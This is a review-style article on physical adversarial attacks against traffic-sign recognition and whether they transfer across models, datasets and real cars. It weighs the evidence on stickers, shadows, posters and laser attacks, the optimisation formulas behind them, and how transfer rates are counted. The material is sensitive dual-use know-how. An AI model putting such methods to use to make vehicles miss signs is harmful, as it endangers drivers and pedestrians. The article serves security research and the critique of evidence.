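# Do physical adversarial attacks on traffic-sign recognition transfer? The evidence across models, datasets, shadow generators and real conditions

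## How sign recognition is attacked and how transfer is measured

A physical adversarial attack on traffic-sign recognition is a deliberate change to the look of a real sign that makes a camera-based recognition system misread or miss it. The change can be a sticker, a shadow, a patch of light or imitated damage, and a human driver can usually still read the sign. Such an attack is a special case of the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model errs on it although it still looks valid to a person. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023), traffic signs suit this research because anyone can print an altered sign and put it in front of a camera, and because sign recognition can rely on camera images alone, so no other sensor corrects a mistake.

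Many cars on the road now have sign recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence of it for at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Carmakers generally keep the models inside these systems secret, so an attacker has to craft the change on a different model, the surrogate, and then try it on the target, the model they want to fool. A change transfers when it succeeds on a target it was not crafted on, with no further optimisation.

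### From camera to sign label

Recognition involves locating signs in the whole road scene (detection) and naming each one, such as "stop" or "speed limit 30" (classification). Some systems do this in separate steps. Software crops each located sign, resizes it to a small square and passes it to a *sign classifier*, a model that names the sign in a cropped image. Other systems use a *sign detector*, a single object-detection network that finds and names signs in the whole scene. The two main types are one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which are fast, and two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which are slower but more accurate.

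Most published attacks target classifiers, and their results do not directly apply to detectors. A classifier receives an image with the sign large and centred and must assign it to one of its classes, so the attacker only has to change which class it picks. A detector has to find the sign at many sizes and positions, against a background the attacker does not control. It can also report no sign at all, a failure that a classifier cannot have. Wang and colleagues use the term "hiding attack" for making a detector miss a real sign, and "appearing attack" for making it report a sign that is not there.

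Measured attack success depends partly on how the image is cropped. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and cropped every photograph by hand before running a classifier on it. One sticker design produced the attackers' chosen wrong label in 100% of stationary tests on one network and 80% on another. With a partly random crop that still kept most of the sign in view, the averages were 70% and 60%. According to a survey by Pavlitska and colleagues, an early test by Lu and colleagues showed that stop-sign posters that had fooled classifiers did not fool the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Lu's group later fooled a detector, but doing so in the real world required large, conspicuous changes to the sign. Several of the early detector studies also used general object detectors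 trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday objects whose only traffic sign is the stop sign, so their results don't cover speed-limit signs.

### The datasets and the two standard networks

Two datasets supply most of the images. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains 51,839 images in 43 classes. The LISA dataset, from the United States, covers 47 types of sign, but the number of images per type varies widely, so researchers usually discard the rare types. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) used a common version of LISA with the 16 most frequent classes and 6,834 images, and shrank the images of both datasets to 32 by 32 pixels.

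Studies that use LISA do not always use the same images, though. Eykholt and colleagues kept 17 classes. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) selects the 16 best-quality signs, with 3,509 training and 1,148 validation images, and tests the stop-sign attack on only 40 stop signs.

Eykholt and colleagues also built the two networks that later studies use as standard targets. LISA-CNN is a small convolutional neural network, a model that passes an image through successive layers of learned filters. It has three such layers, a final decision layer and about 739,000 parameters. GTSRB-CNN combines filters at several scales and has about 16.6 million parameters. The team had no German stop signs for its physical tests, so it trained the original GTSRB-CNN on a version of GTSRB in which American stop signs from LISA replaced the German ones.

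The two names identify architectures more reliably than specific trained models. Eykholt and colleagues reported 91% accuracy for LISA-CNN on clean test images, while Pavlitska and colleagues trained the same architecture themselves and got 99.71%. Reported accuracy varies even for the original trained network, which scored 100% on the clean sign photographs used in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021). Two papers that attack "LISA-CNN" may therefore be attacking networks with different weights and error rates.

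### Kinds of physical perturbation

The perturbation is the difference between the original sign and the sign after the attack. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides physical perturbations into those that touch the sign and those that only change the light falling on it.

Printed patches and posters belong to the contact group. A patch covers part of the sign, often in a shape that resembles graffiti, while a poster replaces the whole face.

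An attacker can cast a shadow on a sign without touching it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, simulate a triangular shadow by separating lightness from colour in the image and multiplying the lightness inside the triangle by a coefficient *k*. They usually set *k* to 0.43, the average they measured in photographs of real shadows. A program like this, which draws a shadow from parameters such as corner points and darkness, is called a *shadow generator*.

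Attacks with projected or reflected light use laser beams, projector patterns or light reflected onto the sign from another surface. They leave no trace on the sign but often depend on dim surroundings or controlled lighting.

Some attacks simulate cracks, rust, fading and dirt on signs. Irshad and colleagues trained an image-generating network on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs, then searched for damage that the network could produce and that would mislead a classifier.

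### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's architecture and parameters and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In a query-based attack, the attacker sees only the target's outputs. They submit an altered image, use the returned label or confidence score to adjust it, and try again. Zhong and colleagues moved the corners of their triangle this way until the label changed, which took an average of 91 queries for LISA-CNN and 127 for GTSRB-CNN at the usual darkness. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the perturbation using only the surrogate, then tests it on the target.

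The term "black-box" covers both query-based and transfer attacks. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define it as a setting in which the attacker can only observe the target's outputs, which describes querying. Zhong and colleagues use it in that sense. Their headline success rates, 98.23% on LISA and 90.47% on GTSRB, were measured on the same networks that guided the search, so they are not transfer rates. Wang and colleagues use the term for transfer, calling their setting "transferability-based black-box". *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also uses it for transfer, from a surrogate to other models and to commercial vehicles.

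"Gray-box" is also used inconsistently. Irshad and colleagues use it for querying a model's confidence scores, whereas *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes it as the common name for transferring white-box perturbations to other models. The label therefore matters less than whether the search for the perturbation ever used an output of the model on which the paper reports success.

Some attacks combine queries with transfer. In a 2017 attack described in the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues queried a target model for its labels, trained a substitute model on them and crafted the perturbation on the substitute. The perturbation must still transfer to the target, but this is presumably easier than transfer from an unrelated model because the substitute was fitted to the target.

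### Expectation over transformation

A perturbation computed for one fixed image often stops working when the camera moves a little. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of optimising for one view, the attacker optimises for the average over many random views:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

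Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $y_t$ the wrong class the attacker wants. $T$ is a distribution of transformations, such as rotations and changes in size or brightness, and $t$ is one random draw from it. The first term favours images that the model assigns to $y_t$ across the draws. The second penalises visible difference from the original, measured by a distance $d$ and weighted by $\lambda$. In practice the attacker draws a handful of transformations at each step and averages over them. Zhong and colleagues average over ten transformed copies and the original, and also vary the darkness of the shadow.

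Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 altered images under 1,000 random transformations each, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of cases on average. They also photographed two 3D-printed objects 100 times each, and the classifier gave the chosen label in 82% of the photographs of a turtle and 59% of those of a baseball. Robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and it extends to real conditions only as far as $T$ resembles them. Eykholt and colleagues thought synthetic transformations might miss some physical effects, so they added photographs of real signs, taken at different distances and angles, to the optimisation.

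The formula uses a single network, $P$, throughout, so a perturbation that fools this surrogate from every angle may still fail on another network.

### The transfer rate and its three denominators

Let $x_i$ be a clean image of a sign, $y_i$ its true class, and $x_i^A$ the version that the attacker has crafted on surrogate A. The transfer rate from A to target B is

$$R_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[f_B(x_i^A)\neq y_i\big]$$

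where $f_B$ is the label that B gives, the bracket counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the set of images that enter the count. This is the attack success rate (ASR) measured on B. Papers differ in their choice of $S$, often without remarking on it.

The simplest denominator is the number of attacked images. Pavlitska and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples they generated, and Zhong and colleagues by all the test images left after removing the very dark ones. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a general review of transfer in image recognition, also uses this denominator. It includes images that B would have misclassified without any attack.

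Another choice is to keep only the images that fooled A. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) defines transfer for examples that have already misled their source model. The rate then leaves out how often the attacker fails to fool the source model.

A third option is to keep only the images that B reads correctly when clean. Eykholt and colleagues apply this rule when testing a single model, counting a misread photograph only if the model correctly read the clean sign from the same distance and angle. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) is stricter, using 1,000 test images that every model in the study classifies correctly.

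An invented example shows how far the three can differ. Suppose an attacker uses A to craft perturbations for 100 sign images. A misreads 60 of the altered images, and B misreads 30, including 24 of the 60 that fooled A. B misreads 10 of the clean images, and the altered versions of those 10 are among its 30 errors.

| Images counted | Number | B's errors among them | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
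| All attacked images | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Images that fooled A | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Images that B reads correctly when clean | 90 | 20 | 22% |

The outcomes are identical in all three rows, but the choice of count can nearly double the reported transfer rate. With the count in the top row, an attack that did nothing would still score 10%, which is B's clean error rate.

In Irshad and colleagues' comparison of laser perturbations, different denominators may explain most of one surrogate network's apparent advantage. Perturbations crafted on MaxViT had an average transfer rate of 38%, compared with 26% for those crafted on ResNet-18. The test set had 604 images, and the published ResNet-18 rates correspond to whole numbers of images out of 604. The MaxViT rates fit whole numbers out of 400, which is how many of the 604 images had fooled MaxViT itself. Dividing MaxViT's successes by 604 would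 lower its average to about 25%, although that figure leaves out any images that did not fool MaxViT but would have fooled another network.

An attack's success rate also depends on whether any wrong label counts (an untargeted attack) or only the label the attacker chose (a targeted one). The repeat of Eykholt's sticker attack in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* scored 100% untargeted and 95.56% targeted on the network it was made for. The gap can be much wider under transfer. In the general image tests of *Adversarial Examples* (2018), most targeted attacks crafted on one network succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on four others. Direction matters too, so the transfer rate from one network to another can't be used to estimate the rate in reverse. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) covers 306 ordered pairs drawn from 18 image classifiers,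 and perturbations made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, while those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG.

### Five questions in one

Wiyatno and colleagues classify transfer by whether the attacked model differs from the model used to create the attack in its network, machine-learning technique or task. With road signs, the sign, the light and the car can also change, so these categories are not enough. Asking whether an attack transfers can mean asking any of five questions.

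To test whether an attack works on another model, researchers keep the altered images the same and change only the network, for example from ResNet-18 to MaxViT. Most measured transfer rates come from tests of this kind.

*Does an attack work on another dataset or sign design?* A network trained on German signs has learned different shapes and classes from one trained on US signs. Eykholt and colleagues targeted "Speed Limit 45" on LISA-CNN and "Speed Limit 80" on GTSRB-CNN, and made a new set of stickers for the second network. Their method worked on both networks, but the results don't show whether either set of stickers would have worked on the other network.

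A triangle of uniform darkness is one of many ways to generate a shadow. A perturbation tuned to it may depend on its sharp edges or exact darkness, and fail when the shadow comes from a different generator or from the sun.

To test whether an attack transfers across physical conditions, researchers keep the model and the sign fixed and vary the distance, angle, weather or camera. One measure is the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stop misleading the model after a given transformation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) takes this measure from earlier work.

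*Does it work on a complete vehicle system?* A car combines an unknown detector with its own camera and software that processes detections over time. In the cars Wang and colleagues tested, this software keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A test on a production car usually changes the model, the training data and the viewing conditions at once, so if the attack fails, the result alone cannot show which change caused the failure.

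## The case that perturbations carry over to unseen models

Several teams that build physical attacks argue that a well-made perturbation will also fool models they had no access to. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, call their altered stop signs "highly transferable, capable of attacking another three state-of-the-art black-box models". Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, claim "high transferability" for their speed-limit signs and list a production car among the systems they fooled. If these teams are right, keeping a model secret gives a carmaker little protection, because an attacker could craft a perturbation on a public detector and expect it to work on a car whose software they have never seen.

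### The shared-feature argument

A feature is a pattern in an image that some part of a trained network responds to, such as the red rim of a speed-limit sign or the white lettering on a stop sign. Training strengthens the network's response to whichever patterns help it label the training images correctly, without engineers choosing them. Two networks with different architectures that learn from the same photographs can draw on the same useful patterns, so they should come to rely on many of the same features.

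The attacker changes the sign to lower the surrogate model's confidence that a sign is there. An effective way to do this is to destroy the features the surrogate uses to detect the sign, which also removes them for any target model that relies on the same features. Partial damage can be enough, because a detector reports an object only when its confidence passes a set threshold, and the attack only has to keep the score below it.

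Jia and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why some attacks transfer better than others. Their hiding attack minimises

$$\text{loss}_H=\frac{c}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1-P_i^j}+\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2$$

where $P_i^j$ is the surrogate's confidence that box $j$ in training image $i$ contains an object, $n$ is the number of images and $k$ the number of boxes considered in each. The fraction grows steeply as the confidence approaches 1 and is smallest when it is 0. The last term keeps the altered sign $x'$ close to the original $x$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. Nothing in this formula requires the sign to resemble anything else.

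A targeted attack succeeds only if the detector still finds an object, gives high confidence to the attacker's chosen label and gives low confidence to every other label. The attacker therefore has to imitate the features of another sign as well as remove those of the original, and Jia and colleagues consider imitation "much more difficult than the feature elimination". All of these conditions must also hold on the unseen model, so a targeted attack has more ways to fail there than one that only removes features.

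Zhao and colleagues designed part of their attack to damage a sign's features before the detector's later layers could combine them into a detection. They passed a clean sign and an altered sign through the same detector and rewarded perturbations that made its internal layers respond differently to the two. Adding this step raised the hiding rate on the surrogate YOLOv3 from 53% to 60% of video frames. They did not compare transfer rates with and without it, and they examined the internal layers of YOLOv3 only, so the idea that different detectors lose the same features is an inference from the attack's success on them.

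### Why physical changes should depend less on one model

Many digital adversarial examples consist of tiny pixel changes fitted to the surrogate's parameters. Printing, distance and camera blur erase such detail, so a physical attack needs larger and smoother changes. Attackers also use the expectation-over-transformation method to optimise over many simulated views. A pattern that works from many distances and angles cannot depend on a quirk of a single image. Supporters of the transfer view argue that it should also be less likely to depend on a quirk of a single network. Zhao and colleagues average the optimisation over many scenes partly for this reason, and Jia and colleagues vary the background behind the sign to avoid overfitting and improve transfer.

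Attackers usually obtain smoothness by penalising total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels. For a perturbation $\delta$ with pixel rows $i$ and columns $j$, this is

$$TV(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\left|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}\right|+\left|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}\right|$$

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adopted this penalty after finding that heavily pixelated patterns lost their effect as the camera moved away. They reported that it made the attack work from farther away, but did not claim that it improved transfer.

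A perturbation can be large and robust to changes in viewpoint and still fail to transfer. *ShapeShifter* (2018) altered the whole face of a stop sign apart from the word "STOP" and optimised over many transformations, yet its three designs failed to transfer to most of the other detectors tested. Versions of Faster R-CNN that used ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and NASNet to extract features still detected the stop sign 13 to 15 times for each design. The version with Inception-ResNet-V2 detected it once for one design, never for another and 12 times for the third. According to the paper, its iterative optimisation was probably the cause. That would fit the overfitting argument, since repeated small steps can tailor a perturbation closely to one surrogate, but optimising over many views did not prevent the problem.

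### Designing a perturbation to transfer

An attacker with several surrogate models can target the attention patterns they share, as Chi and colleagues do in Public Attention Attacks (2023). An attention map shows how much each region of an image contributes to a network's decision. If several known models depend on the same region of a sign, an unseen model may depend on it too, so the attacker directs the perturbation there. However, two networks can use different details within the same region, so a perturbation aimed at it may mislead only one of them.

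Another approach is to optimise one patch against several detectors at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, call their version AdvAD and want it to "capture shared vulnerabilities across architectures". They choose the patch $\hat p$ that minimises a weighted sum:

$$\hat{p}=\arg\min_{p}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,\mathcal{L}_m(\tilde{x},p)$$

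Here $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the attack loss on detector $m$, $\alpha_m$ is that detector's weight and $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly transformed training image. Minimising the sum favours patterns that damage features the detectors share, because these lower several terms at once, while a pattern that exploits a quirk of one detector lowers only one. The weights start equal, and each update takes the most weight from the detector with the largest loss, which stops that detector from dominating the optimisation.

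Zhu and colleagues crafted their main AdvAD patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so SSD, a one-stage detector like YOLOv5, was the only unseen model of the three they tested. They measured detection accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), where a lower score means a stronger attack. On COCO images, SSD scored 32.1 with the AdvAD patch and between 52 and 57 with plain grey, white or random-noise patches. The best competing patch, crafted on a single version of YOLOv5, lowered SSD's score to 37.5. A patch crafted on one model therefore achieved most of the drop, and AdvAD lowered the score by about five more points.

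Zhu and colleagues' comparison of surrogate pairs is some of the best evidence for transfer. A patch crafted on Faster R-CNN and SSD reduced the score of YOLOv5, which it had not been trained against, to 28.2. A patch crafted on YOLOv5 itself and SSD reduced it only to 33.1. In this case the choice of surrogates mattered more than access to the target. The paper gives one figure for each pair and no spread over repeated runs, so chance may account for part of the gap.

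Their results do not support the idea that smoothness helps transfer. Removing the total-variation penalty made the patch much weaker on Faster R-CNN, one of its surrogate models, and raised that detector's mAP from 29.3 to 37.8. The unseen SSD's mAP barely changed, from 32.1 to 31.9.

AdvAD also provides no direct evidence about altered signs. Zhu and colleagues trained the patches on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs. Their simulated street scenes included stop signs, but they put the patches on the backs and sides of trucks. The physical tests covered vehicles and people. Zhu and colleagues claim high success rates for these tests but give only example images, not the rates themselves.

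### Three physical demonstrations

The claim that altered signs transfer rests largely on three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations) produced the stop-sign stickers made to attack LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues did not test transfer in that first study. They thought physical black-box attacks "may also be possible" but left the question open.

Eykholt and colleagues first tested transfer in their 2018 detector study. They printed a full-size altered stop sign as a poster and made two rectangular stickers for a real sign, designing both attacks against YOLOv2. They filmed the signs starting 30 feet (about 9 metres) away until the signs left the camera's view, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

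| Detector | Poster, indoors | Stickers, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 85.6% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (target) | 85.9% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Indoors, the poster worked as well on the target model, Faster R-CNN, as on the surrogate, YOLOv2. The stickers lost more of their effect in transfer than the poster did, both indoors and outdoors, as one would expect if a larger perturbation affects more of the features that detectors share. Moving outdoors weakened the attacks much more on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv2, so a perturbation that works outdoors on its surrogate can still fail there on another model.

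However, the Faster R-CNN figures may overstate the transfer. The version tested reported an object only at a confidence of at least 80%, so a frame in which it detected the stop sign with 75% confidence would count as a success for the attacker. The study gives no results for a clean sign under the same conditions, so it is unknown how many frames Faster R-CNN would have missed without an attack.

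The SIB attack, named after *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the distance to 25 metres. Zhao and colleagues crafted stickers on either YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO, and printed them to cover 20–25% of a real stop sign. They tested phone videos of the sign on SSD and the two-stage detectors R-FCN and Mask R-CNN. They also tested the YOLOv3 stickers on Faster R-CNN and vice versa. SSD could not detect even a clean stop sign beyond 15 metres, so they tested it only on footage from within about 12.5 metres.

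Outdoors, the stickers crafted on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames. In a separate outdoor test filmed from straight ahead, the method hid the sign from Faster R-CNN itself in 67% of frames, so switching models seems to have done little to weaken the attack. The stickers crafted on YOLOv3 did much worse, hiding the sign from other detectors in 9% to 46% of frames, compared with 60% for YOLOv3 itself in the straight-ahead test.

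Stickers made using Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv3 in at least 58% of outdoor frames, while those made using YOLOv3 fooled Faster R-CNN in at most 46%. A simple version of the shared-feature argument has trouble explaining this difference, because features shared by two detectors should help attacks transfer in both directions. The argument needs a further assumption, for example that attacking Faster R-CNN damages more of the shared features than attacking YOLOv3 does.

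SIB also included an appearing attack, a poster 60 centimetres square meant to make detectors report a stop sign. Crafted on YOLOv3 and filmed outdoors, it succeeded in 56.2% of frames on Mask R-CNN, compared with 9% for the hiding stickers crafted on the same surrogate. Jia and colleagues' account of elimination and imitation would suggest the reverse. Zhao and colleagues think Mask R-CNN is especially sensitive to stop signs, which would make a real one hard to hide and a false one easy to create. How easily a target model detects a sign can thus affect transfer separately from the features it shares with the surrogate.

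The highest rates come from FTE, named after *Fooling the Eyes*. Jia and colleagues used YOLOv5 to design whole signs, mostly altered versions of a 40 km/h speed limit sign, and had them made to the material and size specifications of real ones. For the transfer tests, they filmed the signs from straight ahead at 0 to 30 metres and tested four other detectors. The results below are percentages of counted frames, and the mean is calculated from the four published rates.

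| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 95.0 | 95.4 | 71.0 | 97.6 | 89.8 |
| Any wrong label | 99.8 | 100 | 52.2 | 47.8 | 74.9 |
| Appearing | 54.7 | 28.2 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 28.6 |
| One chosen wrong label | 58.6 | 46.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 26.8 |

These averages are consistent with the claim that removing features transfers better than imitating them. Jia and colleagues add that RetinaNet and CenterNet differ more from YOLOv5 in architecture and are less accurate on small, distant signs. These differences may explain their resistance to the chosen-label attack. But CenterNet was also the detector most vulnerable to the hiding attack, so architectural similarity cannot account for both results.

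Jia and colleagues trained the surrogate and all four targets on the same Chinese traffic-sign dataset, TT100K, to compare architectures fairly. Under the shared-feature argument, transfer should be highest when models share training data like this. An attacker who targets a car does not normally have the manufacturer's training images, so the 89.8% for hiding is better evidence of transfer to new architectures than of transfer to vehicles.

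### What the three published rates average

In their later review, Wang and colleagues give transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, with a mean of 51.6%. All three rates can be derived from the original results, but they are based on different amounts of evidence.

| Attack | Printed object | Surrogate | Targets | Distance | Rate in the review | Results behind the rate |
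|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | Two stickers on a stop sign | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | Up to 9 m | 18.9% | 47 of 249 outdoor frames |
| SIB | Stickers on a stop sign | YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN | Four detectors for each surrogate | Up to 25 m | 46.1% | Mean of eight outdoor hiding rates |
| FTE | Whole speed-limit sign | YOLOv5 | Four detectors | Up to 30 m | 89.8% | Mean of four hiding rates |

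The RP2 figure, 18.9%, is the lowest of the four transfer rates in the detector study. It is a reasonable choice for comparing stickers outdoors, but the mean of all four rates is 51%. Using that mean instead would raise the review's overall average from 51.6% to about 62%.

The SIB figure of 46% combines two very different results. The four outdoor rates average 71% for stickers crafted on Faster R-CNN and 21% for those crafted on YOLOv3, so an attacker using either surrogate should not expect 46%. The FTE figure covers only hiding, the attack that transferred best in that study. Including all four kinds of attack would lower it to 55%.

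Counting frames also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Consecutive frames from one approach show the same printed sign in nearly the same light, so 249 frames provide far less information than 249 separate signs would. The three studies show that a physical perturbation can transfer between public detectors, sometimes with almost no loss, but their averages are much less useful for predicting how a new sign will perform on a new model.

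### What the argument predicts

A direct test of this view is a table whose rows are the surrogate models used to craft perturbations and whose columns are the target models attacked with them. The diagonal contains success rates on the surrogates, and the other cells contain transfer rates. If models rely largely on the same features, the transfer rates should be high and close to the diagonal rates, especially when the models share training data. They should also be well above each target's error rate on clean signs. The results for RP2's indoor poster and for the SIB stickers crafted on Faster R-CNN come close to this pattern, although without full clean-sign baselines, while those for the SIB stickers crafted on YOLOv3 do not.

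By the same argument, perturbations should also carry over to closed commercial systems. Traffic signs follow standard designs, so a carmaker's model should have learned many of the same features as a public one, even from different photographs. Early results gave this some support. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that fooled a commercial system "in a consistent manner" in real driving, and claims the first successful physical attack on such a system.

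Jia and colleagues drove a new 2021-model car past their signs. Its system recognised only speed limits and displayed each one after the car had passed the sign. It showed the 40 km/h limit for the original sign, but not for the versions crafted to hide it or to cause any wrong label. This confirms that a perturbation crafted on YOLOv5 could work on an unknown system, but the test used only one car model. If shared features are the reason, the same signs should work on many makes of car. Wang and colleagues later tested this prediction by driving four production models past signs made with RP2, SIB and FTE.

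## The case that success is specific to the model and the setup

Other researchers doubt that physical attacks transfer so easily. An attacker computes a perturbation while holding several things fixed, such as the network, the way the sign is cropped and the range of camera positions, and the attack's success may depend on any of them. If so, a 100% success rate applies only to one network in one setup. A carmaker's system differs from the attacker's in all these respects, so it should be much harder to fool.

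### Distance and angle

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial signs fail against a moving camera. A camera has a fixed resolution, so fine detail on a sign blurs away with distance, and a perturbation that works from one distance may fail from another. A car also films a sign many times as it approaches, so a majority vote over the frames could outweigh a few misreadings.

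To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car and altered the images with three standard methods. The fast sign method changes every pixel by the same amount in one step, the iterative method takes many smaller steps, and L-BFGS searches for a small change just enough to cause the error. They made 100 signs per method against the YOLO detector and 30 per method against a sign classifier, then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, these distances were like viewing a real stop sign from a few metres away. The table gives the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

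| Printed sign | Crafted on YOLO, 0.5 m | Crafted on YOLO, 1.5 m | Crafted on classifier, 0.5 m | Crafted on classifier, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (for comparison) | 65% | 28% | 67% | 30% |
| Fast sign | 57% | 29% | 47% | 7% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 67% | 34% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative signs crafted on YOLO more than halved its detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected them about as often as clean signs. But it missed 72% of the clean signs at that distance, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent.

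The signs crafted on the classifier serve as a transfer test because they were made without using YOLO, but they fit the argument less well. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected only 7% of the fast sign versions, against 30% of the clean signs, so this attack worked better from farther away. Lu and colleagues think this is because the patterns crafted on the classifier were coarser and so easier to make out at a distance. The rates come to only about two and nine detections out of 30 signs, but they suggest that distance mainly weakens fine patterns, which a physical attacker can avoid.

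They also mounted printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors. They gave no detection rates for the drive.

All three methods computed the perturbation for a single view of the sign, so the tests could not show whether a better method could produce one that kept working as the camera approached. Lu and colleagues left that question open, and wrote that adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build such a perturbation.

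### What optimising over views can and cannot fix

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a note published by OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier called it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by just 0.2% restored the correct label. He then optimised the image over many random changes of size, and it misled the classifier across the whole range. When he added rotation, shifting and noise to the optimisation, the resulting image still misled the classifier under those changes too.

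This method, expectation over transformation (EOT), counters Lu and colleagues' original argument about distance, provided the attacker simulates a wide enough range of views. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues sampled sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction. A sign's image grows fivefold as a car approaches from 25 metres away to 5, so an attacker would need a wider range of sizes to cover that approach.

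*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested attacks under conditions they were not optimised for. The target was Deeplab v2, a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or person. The researchers optimised perturbations over random versions of one transformation, then applied a different transformation before the image reached the network. They scored the network by how well its labelled regions overlapped the true ones, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

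| Applied before the network | Optimised for JPEG compression | Optimised for blur | Optimised for colour jitter | Optimised for greyscale | Optimised for no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 19.7 | 30.9 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 47.7 |
| Blur | 31.6 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| Colour jitter | 39.9 | 39.2 | 15.7 | 16.3 | 33.5 |
| Greyscale | 50.0 | 49.3 | 32.0 | 13.6 | 25.2 |
| No change | 11.6 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 24.4 | 15.5 |

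Transfer between transformations was uneven. Perturbations optimised for greyscale images worked almost as well under compression and colour jitter. Those optimised for compression or blur did badly on greyscale images, with scores of about 50, whereas perturbations made without any transformation lowered the score to 25.2. Optimising for the wrong transformation can therefore be worse than optimising for none. This is a problem for physical attacks, because an attacker cannot simulate everything that daylight, weather and a camera do to a sign. However, Arnab and colleagues tested only digital images, and their pixel changes were so small that printing would probably destroy many of them, so their numbers do not apply to stickers and posters.

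Their tests of image size are more directly relevant to transfer between models. A perturbation computed on half-size images cut Deeplab's score on such images to 18% of its clean value, but had almost no effect at three-quarter or full size. A perturbation optimised over all three sizes at once cut the score to 17–20% of its clean value at every size. That same perturbation left two versions of another network, FCN8, at 79% and 74% of their clean scores, whereas perturbations made for those versions cut them to 15% and 26%.

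Making the attack robust to size therefore did little to help it work on a different network. Attackers can sample sizes and angles because they know roughly how these vary on the road, but they can't sample a carmaker's secret network in the same way. The nearest equivalent is to craft the attack on several surrogate networks at once, as Zhu and colleagues did with AdvAD, but this covers only the networks the attacker has.

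An attack that is stronger on the surrogate can also be weaker on the target. When Arnab and colleagues attacked full-size Deeplab in a single step, Deeplab kept 38% of its clean score and FCN8, the target, kept 66%. An iterative attack cut Deeplab to 16% but left FCN8 at 85%. This fits the overfitting explanation for ShapeShifter's poor transfer. However, the number of steps may not be the only cause, because the iterative attack also aimed for a particular wrong label while the single-step attack accepted any error.

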